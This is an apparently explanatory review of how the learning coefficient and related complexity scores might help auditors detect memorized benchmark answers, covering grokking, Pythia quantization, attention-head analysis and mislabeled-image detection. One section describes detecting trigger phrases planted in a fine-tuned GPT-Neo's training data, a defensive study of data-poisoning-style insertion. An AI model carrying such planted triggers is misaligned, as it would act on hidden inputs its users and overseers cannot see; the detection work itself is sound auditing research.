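At the lower settings, weights that affect the loss only mildly add almost nothing to the estimate. That may be reasonable for finding which weights matter in practice, but it means estimates from different studies are not on the same scale. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret only comparisons made with identical settings.

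### Rules and random tables in 2023

At a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023, researchers applied the estimator to small networks that had learned modular addition and to networks that could only memorize. The networks turned each of the two input numbers into a short list of values, combined the lists in one hidden layer, and produced a score for each possible answer. For the memorizing networks, the researchers replaced addition with a random operation. Swapping the two numbers still left the answer unchanged, but the answers otherwise followed no rule.

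The coefficient grew in proportion to the modulus *p* for addition and roughly in proportion to *p*² for the random tables. This is what one would expect if the coefficient reflects how much the network has to store, since the circular method needs a position for each of the *p* numbers and a table needs an answer for each pair. For tables with *p* up to 25, the estimate was almost exactly the number of memorized answers plus a constant. For addition, the estimates were within a factor of about two of the theoretical value.

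Addition networks often learn several copies of the circular method, each using a different frequency. At the largest modulus in the experiment, networks had between four and seven copies, but their learning coefficients were within about 10% of each other. The researchers had expected other measures of effective dimension to grow with the number of copies, so this result favored the learning coefficient.

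The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers trusted their memorization results mainly for *p* up to 25, because the networks struggled to fit larger tables, while the addition experiments started at 23, so the two ranges barely overlap. Second, the memorizing networks were trained on different data from the addition networks. The experiment therefore shows that random data need a more complex solution than orderly data. An auditor with a benchmark score has to tell apart two solutions to the same problem, which is somewhat harder.

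### Following the coefficient through grokking

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training pairs and later learns the rule, so the learning coefficient can be tested on both kinds of solution with the same data. Researchers first reported grokking in 2022, in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. The hackathon team estimated the coefficient at checkpoints during training on addition modulo 53. The estimate used only training data, yet it closely tracked the loss on held-out pairs. The start of generalization was hard to identify in the first plots, but a later run with a published software package showed the same close match.

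An auditor who could estimate test loss from the training data wouldn't need fresh questions. But a follow-up comparison found that the size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) followed nearly the same curve as the learning coefficient. The two seem to measure the same thing in this setup, and the size of the weights takes one line of code to compute. The result also fits Varma and colleagues' argument that the network comes to favor the general method because it needs smaller weights. The coefficient and the weight size diverge in some larger networks, so the coefficient may still add information there.

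Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, training 500 networks on 40% of the pairs modulo 53. Only 168 grokked. Lakkapragada tested whether the time between memorizing and generalizing depends exponentially on the change in free energy, by analogy with chemical reaction rates. The trend had the predicted direction, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in timing. This isn't too surprising, because the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the energy barrier between the start and the end, and Lakkapragada measured only the start and the end.

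Cullen and colleagues give the most detailed account. Their networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, each of which squared its input, and were again trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 53. Averaged over 100 random starts, the learning coefficient rose to a peak once the networks had fit the training pairs, then fell as accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply. They interpret this as a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler general one, both of which fit the training data almost perfectly.

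The paper's theory supports this account less well than its measurements do, because it gives the general solution a higher coefficient than the memorizing one, when it should be lower. For a network with *K* hidden neurons, the derived coefficient is between *p*(2*p* − 1)/2 and *pK*/2 if the network has memorized the training pairs, and *K*(3*p* − 1)/2 for a typical late solution that has learned the rule. With *p* = 53 and *K* = 1,024, the coefficient should be between about 2,780 and 27,140 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the general one.

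One reason is that the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only weights in the second, while the other formula counts both layers. Cullen and colleagues also note that a special solution may use only some of the neurons effectively, which would lower its coefficient. The general solution would have to use at most 343 of its 1,024 neurons to get below the upper limit for memorization, and at most 35 to get below the lower limit. A figure as low as 35 seems unlikely, because Cullen and colleagues found that the final coefficient kept growing in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width had learned to generalize.

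In the 2026 experiment, doubling a network's width roughly doubled its coefficient, even though the rule and the accuracy stayed the same. This makes the coefficient hard to use as a measure of the rule itself. Larger networks had only slightly higher coefficients in the 2023 experiment. The two experiments used different activation functions, loss functions and sampling settings, and it isn't clear which of these explains the difference.

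### Estimates away from a minimum

The definition of λ assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss, but a network in the middle of training is usually on a slope. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) calculates the estimate when the loss is a straight slope of steepness *g*. The samples move downhill until the pull toward the trained weights stops them, and the estimate is −(*n*β)²*g*²/γ. With γ = 5 and a slope of 0.1, this is −1.8 at *n*β = 30 and −51 at *n*β = 160. These numbers don't measure complexity, but in a plot over training they would look like a change in it. The hackathon team tried to avoid the problem by sampling only in directions at right angles to the slope.

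Cai proposes measuring how much the loss varies among the samples instead of its average rise, which removes the need for a baseline loss. But small batches add noise to each loss measurement. In five networks trained on handwritten digits, this noise made up an estimated 77.5% of the measured variance at one checkpoint partway through training. Correcting for the noise changed the shape of the curves, which researchers interpret when they study grokking. The uncorrected curves declined from that checkpoint on, while the corrected ones reached a low and rose again. The corrected measure still gives a positive value on a straight slope, so it doesn't solve the first problem.

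The learning coefficient can also change when no new mechanism appears. The post *when does the local learning coefficient track circuit* describes tests on toy networks that store several features in a small space. In the standard setting, the network reorganized its features. In another setting it never did, yet the coefficient drifted about three times as much, so using the coefficient alone to tell which network had reorganized would have given the wrong answer.

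### From a low coefficient to skill

Even if the estimates were perfect, a low coefficient would be weak evidence of skill unless the training loss was also low. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the 53 answers the same probability has no skill, but it can have a very low coefficient. So can a network that is early in memorization. If the coefficient roughly tracks the number of memorized answers, as it did for the random tables, a network that has memorized 100 of 1,124 pairs will have a lower coefficient than one that has memorized them all, and perhaps lower than one that has learned the rule.

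The free energy includes training loss, which the coefficient leaves out. Uniform guessing has a loss of ln 53 = 3.97 nats per pair, or about 4,460 nats over 1,124 pairs. A rule that fits perfectly with a coefficient of 300 has a complexity term of only 300 × ln 1,124 ≈ 2,110 nats, so its free energy is lower despite its higher coefficient. Comparing coefficients is therefore of little use unless the two solutions have about the same training loss. In the grokking experiments the losses are nearly the same, because both phases get almost every training pair right.

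Even equal loss isn't enough, because the coefficient depends on how the network represents a solution. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight *w* between 0 and 1:

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8)\,f_2(x).$$

Here *f*₁ is a simple function that returns its input, and *f*₂ is a random lookup table. If the table is the right answer, the best weight is 0 and the squared error grows as *w*¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. If the simple function is the right answer, the best weight is 1 and the squared error grows as the square of the distance from 1, so λ = 1/2. Suppose the squared difference between the two functions averages 1. Then about 56% of the possible weights keep the squared error below ε = 10⁻⁴ for the table, but only 0.13% do for the simple function. The table has the lower coefficient, although it takes far more bits to write down.

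Lau and colleagues rightly call this example contrived, since weights in a real network don't mix two ready-made functions. Lakkapragada mentions a less artificial case. On a task of fitting waves, a wide network meant to memorize had a lower coefficient than a simple model built from waves, because the wide network had so many redundant weights. Lakkapragada gives no figures, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that comparing coefficients across different architectures is a bad idea. An auditor comparing two companies' models would be making that kind of comparison.

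The link between λ and skill also rests on assumptions that modular addition doesn't meet. The formula λ/*n* holds as the number of independent examples grows without limit, but there are only 2,809 pairs modulo 53. The formula also describes Bayesian learning, in which probability shifts as examples accumulate, while grokking happens during continued training on a fixed set of examples. In an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, who helped develop the estimator, said that carrying predictions from Bayesian learning over to training is "not a theoretically justified step at this point". Murfet thinks one can make such predictions anyway and test them by experiment. That seems right to the extent that the experiments resemble the intended use, but the best ones so far use tiny networks with a known rule.

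### Networks that hold a rule and a table

A network can learn the rule for modular addition and memorize wrong answers at the same time. Networks in *To grok or not to grok* did both when trained without weight decay on half of the addition pairs, with 35% of the training answers made wrong. This doesn't fit the idea, which grokking naturally suggests, that training moves a network from memorizing to generalizing. With enough weight decay, networks given the same data scored only about 65% on the training answers and 100% on new pairs, because they gave the correct sum even where the training data had a wrong one.

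*To grok or not to grok* also reports that memorization and the rule depended largely on different neurons. Removing the neurons with the least regular wave pattern in their weights lowered accuracy on the wrong answers and left accuracy on new pairs high. Removing the most regular ones did the reverse. If a loss is the sum of two parts that depend on separate weights, their learning coefficients add. The coefficient of such a network should therefore combine a small part for the rule with a larger part for the wrong answers, so it would be high even though the network's skill would be nearly perfect.

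Comparing networks with matched loss still helps here. A network that memorized every training answer would have the same low loss as one that used the rule for 65% of them and memorized the other 35%. The second should have a lower learning coefficient because it has fewer answers to store, and the size of the difference would indicate roughly how much of the training data the rule covers. However, this comparison requires a pure memorizer with the same architecture and training data, which no one has for a language model.

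Networks don't always learn in the order seen in grokking. Liu and Lu found that early in training, their networks learned the wrong answers faster than the correct ones. They think this is because wrong answers produce a larger correction per example when each step uses the whole training set. The networks were then learning both kinds of answer at different speeds, and didn't switch from one to the other at a single moment.

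Language models are probably closer to this mixed case than to grokking. Murfet describes transformers with about 3 million parameters that went through four or five stages of training, mostly invisible in the loss curve. He says it is unclear whether such stages matter in very large models. However, Li et al., in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining*, describe a transition from memorization to generalization during language model pretraining. They track it by comparing the paths that training examples take through the model's components, which lets them follow examples separately.

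The learning coefficient of a whole language model can't show whether the model memorized a particular benchmark's answers. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies the estimator to a language model, but a leaked answer key would be as hard to detect in the result as in a count of all memorized bits. If each memorized answer adds about 1 to the coefficient, as in the random tables, a leaked benchmark of 1,000 questions would add about 1,000. But the coefficient could already be in the tens of thousands in a network with only 1,024 hidden neurons, and its estimate could change several-fold with the choice of β.

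## Learning coefficients and compressibility in the Pythia language models

Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a language model, so researchers need another way to check their estimates, such as compressing the model. If a higher coefficient means that the weights hold more information, a model with a higher coefficient should be harder to compress. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (October 2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues tested this prediction on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

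### Sending the model, then the data

The theory starts from a two-part code, in which a sender transmits a dataset by first describing a model and then sending the data in a code built from that model's probabilities. The receiver already knows the network's architecture, so the sender describes the model by giving its weights. Specifying the weights more precisely takes more bits but shortens the code for the data.

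Describing the weights precisely enough to keep the loss within ε of its minimum takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, because each halving of ε adds λ bits. Encoding the data then takes up to ε more bits per example than it would at the minimum loss. The table shows the results for λ = 100 and a million examples, leaving out constant terms.

| Allowed excess loss per example | Bits for the model | Extra bits for the data | Total |
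|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits | 664 | 10,000 | 10,664 |
| 0.0001 bits | 1,329 | 100 | 1,429 |
| 0.000001 bits | 1,993 | 1 | 1,994 |

The best precision here is close to 0.0001. With ten times as many examples it would be ten times finer, and the model would take another 332 bits. The best ε therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and the cost of the model grows as λ log *n*. Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code whose excess length, compared with a code built from the true probabilities, is

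$$R_n = \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded term}.$$

Here *m* is the whole number from the volume formula, and the middle term disappears when *m* = 1. The leading term is the same λ log *n* that penalizes complexity in the free energy.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities. Words in a text aren't independent, so Urdshals and colleagues treat each chunk of training text as one example. They also warn that the theory covers how well a model compresses internet text and can't yet explain the model's capabilities or what it gains in post-training, which are the things a benchmark auditor is interested in.

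### How many bits each weight needs

Quantization compresses a model by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values. With *d* weights and a spacing of *h* between values, each point on the grid stands for a small cell of volume about *h*ᵈ. If the cell is no larger than the region of low loss, whose volume is about ε^λ, rounding should keep the loss within ε. Setting the two volumes equal and solving for the number of bits per weight, log₂(1/*h*), gives

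$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

For ε = 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004, the logarithm is 8. A network with λ = *d*/2 then needs 4 bits per weight and one with λ = *d*/8 needs 1 bit. With a billion weights, the first network takes 500 megabytes and the second takes 125.

This argument is informal, and it compares volumes while ignoring their shapes. Suppose a network has two weights, each with a range of width 1, and the tolerance for added loss is 1/256. The loss rises as the square of the error in the first weight and doesn't depend on the second. Then λ = 1/2 and *d* = 2, so the formula gives 2 bits per weight, or a spacing of 1/4. Rounding can then move the first weight by 1/8, which raises the loss by 1/64, four times the tolerance. An evenly spaced grid needs 3 bits per weight to stay within the tolerance, because it uses as many bits for the second weight as for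 the first.

### Quantizing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps and skipped later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable. At each checkpoint they found the smallest number of levels per weight that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. They chose 0.5 because the loss starts to climb steeply at about that point. They then compared this number with the estimated learning coefficient.

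Checkpoints with higher learning coefficients needed more levels. Over a long stretch of training, a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in the number of levels (R² = 0.98). But Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fits, so this figure describes only the part of training where the relationship was linear.

Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models showed a weaker relationship with the learning coefficient. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, models with higher coefficients mostly tolerated less compression, but the trend leveled off late in training for the largest model. Adding random noise in proportion to each weight had roughly the expected effect, while noise of a fixed size gave no simple pattern. Removing attention heads (the components that let a transformer use earlier tokens) gave curves too erratic to compare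 with the coefficient.

The straight line is weaker support for the formula than it looks, because the formula predicts the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels. If an increase of 50 in the coefficient takes a model from 16 levels to 32, the formula predicts that another 50 will take it to 64, while a straight line gives 48. The two are hard to tell apart over a short range. The absolute numbers are also far off. The estimated coefficients are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. With λ = 300, 6.9 billion weights and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 0.00000004 bits per weight, which is far too small to be realistic. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values among the estimator's problems and acknowledge that the true coefficients are unknown. They therefore compare estimates only within one model, with the settings held fixed.

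Those settings, *n*β = 30 and a pull toward the trained weights of γ = 300, may explain part of the correlation. By the formula for a single weight given earlier, a weight with *a* = 1 then adds 0.08 to the estimate instead of 0.5, and one with *a* = 0.1 adds 0.01. This makes the estimate nearly proportional to how sharply the loss rises when the weights move, and rounding the weights tests much the same thing. The agreement is useful evidence that the estimator measures a real property of large models, but we would expect it even if neither number measured stored information very well.

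Training time is another problem, because the coefficient and the number of levels both rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues found that the levels formed much the same curves when plotted against the training step as when plotted against the coefficient. Any other quantity that rises steadily during training could show a similar correlation with the number of levels. A stricter test would compare models at the same step that had trained on different datasets, some with more to memorize than others.

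### The effect of the learning rate

How easily a model can be quantized also depends on training settings. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) tracked the damage from quantization during the training of six families of open models. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the damage stayed roughly level over about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the rate. They also trained versions of a small model on different amounts of data, from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. After they lowered the learning rate, quantization did about the same damage to each version.

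Part of the jump could reflect new information, since models also get better at predicting text when the learning rate falls. But Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that training with a higher learning rate could make a model easier to quantize, with about the same loss. So two models can predict text about equally well but differ in compressibility because their developers used different learning rates. Pythia's learning rate fell throughout the checkpoints in the 2025 experiment, which therefore can't separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of storing more information.

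### Why a rising coefficient is no sign of cheating

In the grokking experiments, the coefficient fell when a network switched from memorizing answers to using the rule. In the Pythia models it mostly rose, and it did so smoothly in all but the three smallest. These models were learning grammar, facts and ways of solving problems at the same time, all of which take information to store. A higher coefficient can therefore come from more skill, more memorization or both. Urdshals and colleagues cite the difference between memorized and general solutions as a reason to measure complexity, but they didn't compare models that differed in how much they had memorized.

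The loss tolerance is also far too coarse to detect memorized benchmark answers. A rise of 0.5 nats cuts the typical probability of the right token by 39%. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 1,000 four-option questions that it would otherwise have to guess. This lowers its loss by ln 4 = 1.39 nats per answer, or 1,386 nats in total. Averaged over 100 billion tokens of training text, that is 0.000000014 nats per token, and the tolerance is 36 million times as large. Quantization could erase all 1,000 answers without bringing the loss anywhere near the threshold. A smaller tolerance would hardly help as long as the loss is an average over general text.

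### Measuring one component or one kind of text

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) narrowed the measurement in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They perturbed only the weights of a chosen component and computed the loss on a chosen kind of text. The formula for the estimate is otherwise unchanged.

Wang and colleagues applied this to a transformer with about 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers. Some heads carry out a simple procedure. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Other heads mostly store common sequences of words, such as "Associated Press". In the second layer, the coefficient was lower for heads with simple procedures and higher for heads that stored more sequences. The researchers counted the sequences separately,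 by disabling each head and checking which predictions worsened most. These counts explained 78% of the variation in the coefficient among heads in one layer and 81% in the other, though each layer has only eight heads.

This is the closest parallel in a language model to the table and the rule in modular addition. But common phrases are general patterns of English that help with new text, so storing them isn't the kind of memorization that matters for a benchmark. Wang and colleagues prefer to avoid the word "memorization" when they interpret changes in the coefficient, because they find its meaning unclear.

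Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. When they disabled it, the predictions that worsened most did involve more punctuation and special characters. A similar comparison of code and general text in Pythia-70M identified most of the heads that copy repeated sequences.

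Findings like these are harder to confirm in larger models. With modular addition, researchers could check the coefficient against a mechanism they already understood. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) lists the lack of any such independently identified mechanism in pretrained language models as an obstacle. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the validation so far preliminary, though it mentions that related estimators have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter model.

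### What a benchmark version would need

A benchmark-specific coefficient would use the benchmark's questions and answers as the chosen text. Computing time should be manageable, since one estimate for the whole of Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on a single graphics processor, but interpreting the result would be harder.

The auditor would need new questions of the same kind for comparison, because the coefficient differs between subjects anyway. In Wang and colleagues' small model, it was higher for mathematics abstracts than for physics abstracts, and higher for physics than for economics, so a high value on a mathematics benchmark would mean little by itself.

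The estimator also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss. Training lowers the average loss on all the training text, so the weights may not be at a minimum of the loss on a single benchmark. They are probably closer to a minimum for memorized questions than for new ones, so the estimates for the two groups could have different errors. A difference between the groups might still reveal exposure, but it wouldn't necessarily be a difference in complexity. To interpret it, researchers would have to run the method on models contaminated on purpose, such as the HUBBLE models.

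An auditor with suitable new questions could also measure inflation directly by comparing the model's scores on the old and new questions. The coefficient would be worth computing only if it added information, such as which component holds the answers. Finding which answers the model memorized requires a score for each example.

### When compression implies generalization

Even a perfect measure of compressibility would help an auditor only if compressibility were related to skill. The earlier bound for short rules connects the two, but it requires the description length of the trained network, which is hard to calculate. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating that length from the training run.

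In a prequential code, the sender transmits the training answers in blocks and never sends any weights. After each block, the sender and receiver train identical networks on all the answers sent so far, and the sender uses its network to encode the next block. The regret is the total length of this code minus the length of the same answers encoded with the final network.

Suppose there are 1,000 four-option questions in blocks of 100. If the answers are random, each takes 2 bits to encode no matter how many came before, for a total of 2,000. A final network that has memorized them all needs almost no bits, so the regret is about 2,000. If the answers follow a rule that the network learns from the first block, that block takes 200 bits and the other 900 answers might take 0.1 bits each. The total is 290 bits, and the regret is about the same if the final network again needs almost none. Both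 networks get every training answer right, but the one that memorized has about seven times the regret.

Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the final weights, in a code suited to the training procedure. The proof requires that the network fit its training answers almost perfectly and that the probability it gives them be at least their probability given the weights. The second condition can fail under strong memorization, when the weights almost identify the training answers, so the theorem may not apply to the models an auditor would worry about most.

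They then derive a bound on the test error for a fixed test set that comes from a random split of one pool of examples. For deterministic training, the bound is too weak to exclude anything. It includes the information needed to specify which examples went into the training set, and twenty examples can be split into ten for training and ten for testing in 184,756 ways. If a network is wrong on ten of the twenty examples, a random split has a 1 in 184,756 chance of putting all ten in the test set. The bound excludes only outcomes less likely than that, so it allows a test error of 100% even with zero regret. The same happens with sets of any size.

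The experiments are more convincing. Yang and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled photographs, and measured the gap between training and test performance. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with this gap, compared with at most 0.84 for the earlier measures they tested. They also found strong correlations for 99 networks on the harder CIFAR-100, but haven't tested language models. The regret probably does well because each block tests the network on examples it hasn't trained on yet, so its success may be due more to holding data back than to compression.

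An auditor usually has only a finished model, and it is too late to hold any questions out of its training data. Computing the regret on a benchmark would require a starting model that had never seen the questions. If the starting model had already memorized the answers, every block would take few bits to encode, and the low regret would look like skill.

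## Complexity scores for single examples: mislabeled digits and planted sentences

The learning coefficient is calculated from an average loss over many examples, and one memorized answer barely affects that average. An auditor therefore has to look at each example's loss separately to find which benchmark answers a model has memorized.

In April 2025 Maxwell Adam published a way to do this in a post called *Interpreting Complexity*. It uses the same sampling method as the ordinary estimate, which perturbs the trained weights at random while keeping the average loss low. At every step, the program also records the loss ℓᵢ on each example. The per-sample learning coefficient is the average rise in that loss:

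$$\hat\lambda_i = \beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_i(w)] - \ell_i(w^*)\big).$$

The sum of these scores over the training examples is the estimate for the whole network. (The post uses a different constant factor, which doesn't change the ranking of examples.) Recording the losses of a small network over 1,000 steps with 3,000 images took about 30 seconds on a laptop.

### Why a memorized answer should score higher

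Suppose *k* training examples depend on a particular weight, and moving it by *w* raises the loss on each of them by *aw*². The sampling distribution penalizes the total rise, *kaw*², so a weight that matters to few examples can move further. The average rise in loss on each of those examples is then

$$\frac{a}{2k\beta a + \gamma},$$

where γ is again the pull toward the trained weights. The table uses 1,000 training examples with *n*β = 30, γ = 5 and *a* = 1.

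| Examples that depend on the weight | Average rise in loss on each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 |
| 10 | 0.179 |
| 100 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 |

An answer stored in its own weight scores 13 times as high as one produced by a method that all the examples share. But a general method that only ten examples use scores almost as high as pure memorization. Copying makes memorization harder to detect, because each of 100 copies of a memorized answer scores less than half as high as a single copy would. Widely copied benchmark items are also the ones a model is most likely to have memorized.

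### A network that stores one point

Adam illustrates the fragility of memorization with a network of two neurons that has to output a large value when its input is exactly *p* and zero otherwise. Each neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which its output grows linearly. One neuron has its threshold just below *p*, at *p* − ε, and the other has its threshold at *p* + ε and the opposite sign. With *p* = 5, ε = 0.01 and a target output of 1, the slope has to be 100.

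This network doesn't quite work as the post describes it, because the second neuron stops the rise but leaves the output at 2 for every input above 5.01. Adding a third neuron fixes this. With slopes of 100, −200 and 100 starting at 4.99, 5 and 5.01, the output spikes to 1 at 5 and is zero outside the interval from 4.99 to 5.01.

If all three thresholds move up by 0.01, the peak moves to 5.01 and the output at 5 drops from 1 to 0, so the squared error on the stored point is 1. In a network that doubles its input using a single weight of 2, raising that weight by 0.01 moves the output for 5 from 10 to 10.05, a squared error of only 0.0025.

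The example also shows why one might perturb the weights instead of computing a gradient, the slope of the loss at the trained weights. When the stored point has exactly the right output, its squared error is at a minimum, so its gradient is zero even though the loss rises steeply a short distance away. The spike's width is also linked to description length, since placing a threshold to within 0.01 takes about 6.6 digits after the binary point, and each halving of the width takes one more.

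However, the spike at a stored point can be wide. If the nearest other training inputs are 4 and 6, the thresholds can be at 4, 5 and 6 with slopes of 1, −2 and 1. Moving all three thresholds by 0.01 then lowers the output at 5 only from 1 to 0.99. Memorization is fragile mainly when similar inputs need different answers, as with a mislabeled digit that looks like thousands of correctly labeled ones. It is much less clear that a benchmark item meets this condition, because its correct answer agrees with the general method if the model has one.

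### Finding mislabeled digits

The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Adam gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and trained a two-layer classifier with 256 hidden neurons. The classifier became almost perfect on both the mislabeled images and the regular test set, so it had learned to recognize digits and also memorized the wrong labels.

The mislabeled images had clearly higher per-sample coefficients than the correctly labeled ones. Both groups had about the same low loss before sampling, and the difference appeared after a couple of steps. This is the most encouraging part of the result, because a test based on loss alone could hardly have told the two groups apart.

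An average discards the order in which the losses rose and fell, so Adam also kept the whole sequence for each image. This loss trace is the rise in loss after each step *t*:

$$T_i(t) = \ell_i(w_t) - \ell_i(w^*).$$

A linear model trained on the traces identified mislabeled images with an accuracy above 0.95 and a precision of 0.96, meaning that 96% of the images it flagged were mislabeled. How good this is depends on what share of all the images were mislabeled. If 10% were, a classifier that flagged nothing would already be 90% accurate, and an accuracy of 0.95 with this precision would mean catching only about half of the mislabeled images. If half were mislabeled, the same scores would mean catching about 94% of them.

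An auditor would also struggle to reuse such a classifier. In the discussion under the post, Zach Furman explains that the traces are useful because they show which examples' losses rise and fall together at the same weights. Traces from different runs pass through different weights, so there is no reason to expect a linear model fitted to one run to work on another. To fit a new one, the auditor would need examples that the audited model is known to have memorized and others it is known not to have seen.

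Traces of images with the same label clustered tightly even before training, so some patterns in the traces don't come from learning. Adam thinks this happens because random changes to the weights raise or lower the score for a whole label at once. The separate cluster of mislabeled images is better evidence of memorization, because it appeared only as training went on.

The sampling temperature, 1/β, also matters. At high temperatures the normalized traces of mislabeled and normal images looked alike, and they became easier to tell apart as the temperature fell. The formula above predicts something similar. At 100 times the temperature, the first and last rows of the table would be 0.200 and 0.179, so the score would hardly separate memorized answers from general ones. A higher temperature weakens the penalty on loss, which should expose even widely used mechanisms to damage. The post's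 explanation, that high temperatures damage only the mechanisms few examples use, therefore seems backwards.

### Planted strings in a language model

In the second experiment, Adam fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open language model, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The training data also contained a few planted strings, each a trigger phrase followed by an unusual continuation. The post lists four planted strings and seven ordinary ones, with their scores and losses before sampling began.

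| String | Per-sample coefficient | Initial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: one word repeated ten times | 363.9 | 5.41 |
| Planted: a long run of scrambled letters and digits | 322.8 | 10.12 |
| Planted: a long run of zeros and ones | 317.8 | 7.33 |
| Planted: a sentence about a 3D-printed gun | 269.9 | 4.94 |
| Seven ordinary story openings | 169.5 to 217.1 | 4.30 to 6.44 |

All four planted strings scored higher than the other seven. If the eleven strings had been alike, the chance of this would have been 1 in 330. But three of the planted strings contain text that no children's story would, and the fourth is ordinary English on a topic foreign to the collection. A score that only measured how unusual a string is could therefore have produced the same ranking.

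The initial losses are a more serious problem. A model that has memorized a string should give each token a high probability, so its loss should be close to zero. If the listed losses are averages per token in nats, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token was 0.7% for the gun sentence and 0.004% for the scrambled letters. The scrambled letters' loss of 10.1 is barely better than the 10.8 GPT-Neo would get by guessing uniformly among its roughly 50,000 tokens. The planted strings also tended to have higher losses than the ordinary ones, though memorization should make them lower.

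The figures could instead be totals for each string. A total of 5 nats over 50 tokens is 0.1 per token, or a typical probability of about 90%, which would fit memorization. But the ordinary stories have similar totals, so the model would be able to reproduce them nearly as well. The table doesn't compare strings the model had memorized with strings it hadn't under either reading.

Adam takes the overlap in initial losses as a sign that the score measures fragility and not just difficulty. The overlap shows that the score doesn't simply restate the loss, but not whether it reflects memorization or unfamiliar text. A simple control would be to fine-tune a second copy of GPT-Neo on the same stories without the planted strings, then score the strings in both models. If the run of zeros and ones scored around 318 in both, the score would be detecting unfamiliar text rather than memorization.

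The post also describes a detector that needs no labels. It runs an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, on the normalized traces, and it gave the planted strings higher anomaly scores than the ordinary ones. This result has the same weakness, because the planted strings were outliers before the model saw them. Adam acknowledges that simpler methods based on each example's gradient can work on such obvious cases, but expects the sampling method to do better on subtler ones, particularly once training has converged and gradients are near zero. The losses on these strings were between 5 and 10, far from convergence, so the experiment didn't test that expectation.

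### Curvature around each image

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, had more thorough evidence for a different score. They measured how sharply the loss bends when the image changes, while the learning coefficient depends on changes to the weights. For each image *x*, they moved every pixel up or down by a small amount *h* in a random pattern *v* and checked how much the gradient of the loss changed. They averaged this over *m* patterns and all *T* passes through the training data:

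$$\text{Curv}(x) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big\lVert \nabla_x \ell_t(x+hv_j) - \nabla_x \ell_t(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

Garg and colleagues compared their scores with memorization scores published by Feldman and Zhang, who measured how a network's prediction for an image changes when the image is left out of training. Feldman and Zhang's method took thousands of training runs, while Garg and colleagues needed one. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.82 for CIFAR-100 and 0.72 for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. For the images with the highest memorization scores, it was 0.90 for CIFAR-100 and 0.87 for ImageNet.

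These numbers are cosine similarities. Unlike correlation, cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average from each list, so two lists of positive numbers can score high without being related. Unrelated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Garg and colleagues accept that their figures are aggregate and don't establish a match image by image. The comparison is still informative, because three other measures of memorization reached only 0.51 to 0.61 on CIFAR-100.

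They also tested whether curvature can be used to find wrong labels. The table shows the AUC when 10% of the labels were wrong. Forgetting time is how long a network takes to forget an image after training switches to different images.

| Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the label | 96.1% | 81.5% | 83.4% |
| Curvature | 99.9% | 92.9% | 84.3% |
| Forgetting time | 99.5% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
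| Curvature and forgetting time | not tested | 94.8% | 91.9% |

Mislabeled MNIST digits are evidently easy to find, since even low model confidence identifies them well. Finding them is therefore weak evidence that any new score works, including the per-sample learning coefficient. On CIFAR-100, curvature alone was hardly better than low confidence.

Averaging curvature over training is a problem for auditors, who often have only the finished model. When Garg and colleagues measured curvature only at the end of training, the similarity on CIFAR-100 dropped from 0.82 to 0.18. Curvature around the training images rose until the network began to overfit, then fell. Once a network classifies an image correctly, further training makes it more confident, and at high confidence a small change to the image hardly affects the loss. In the simplest case, with two classes, the curvature with respect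 to the network's output is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the right answer. This curvature is 0.09 at 90% confidence and 0.001 at 99.9%.

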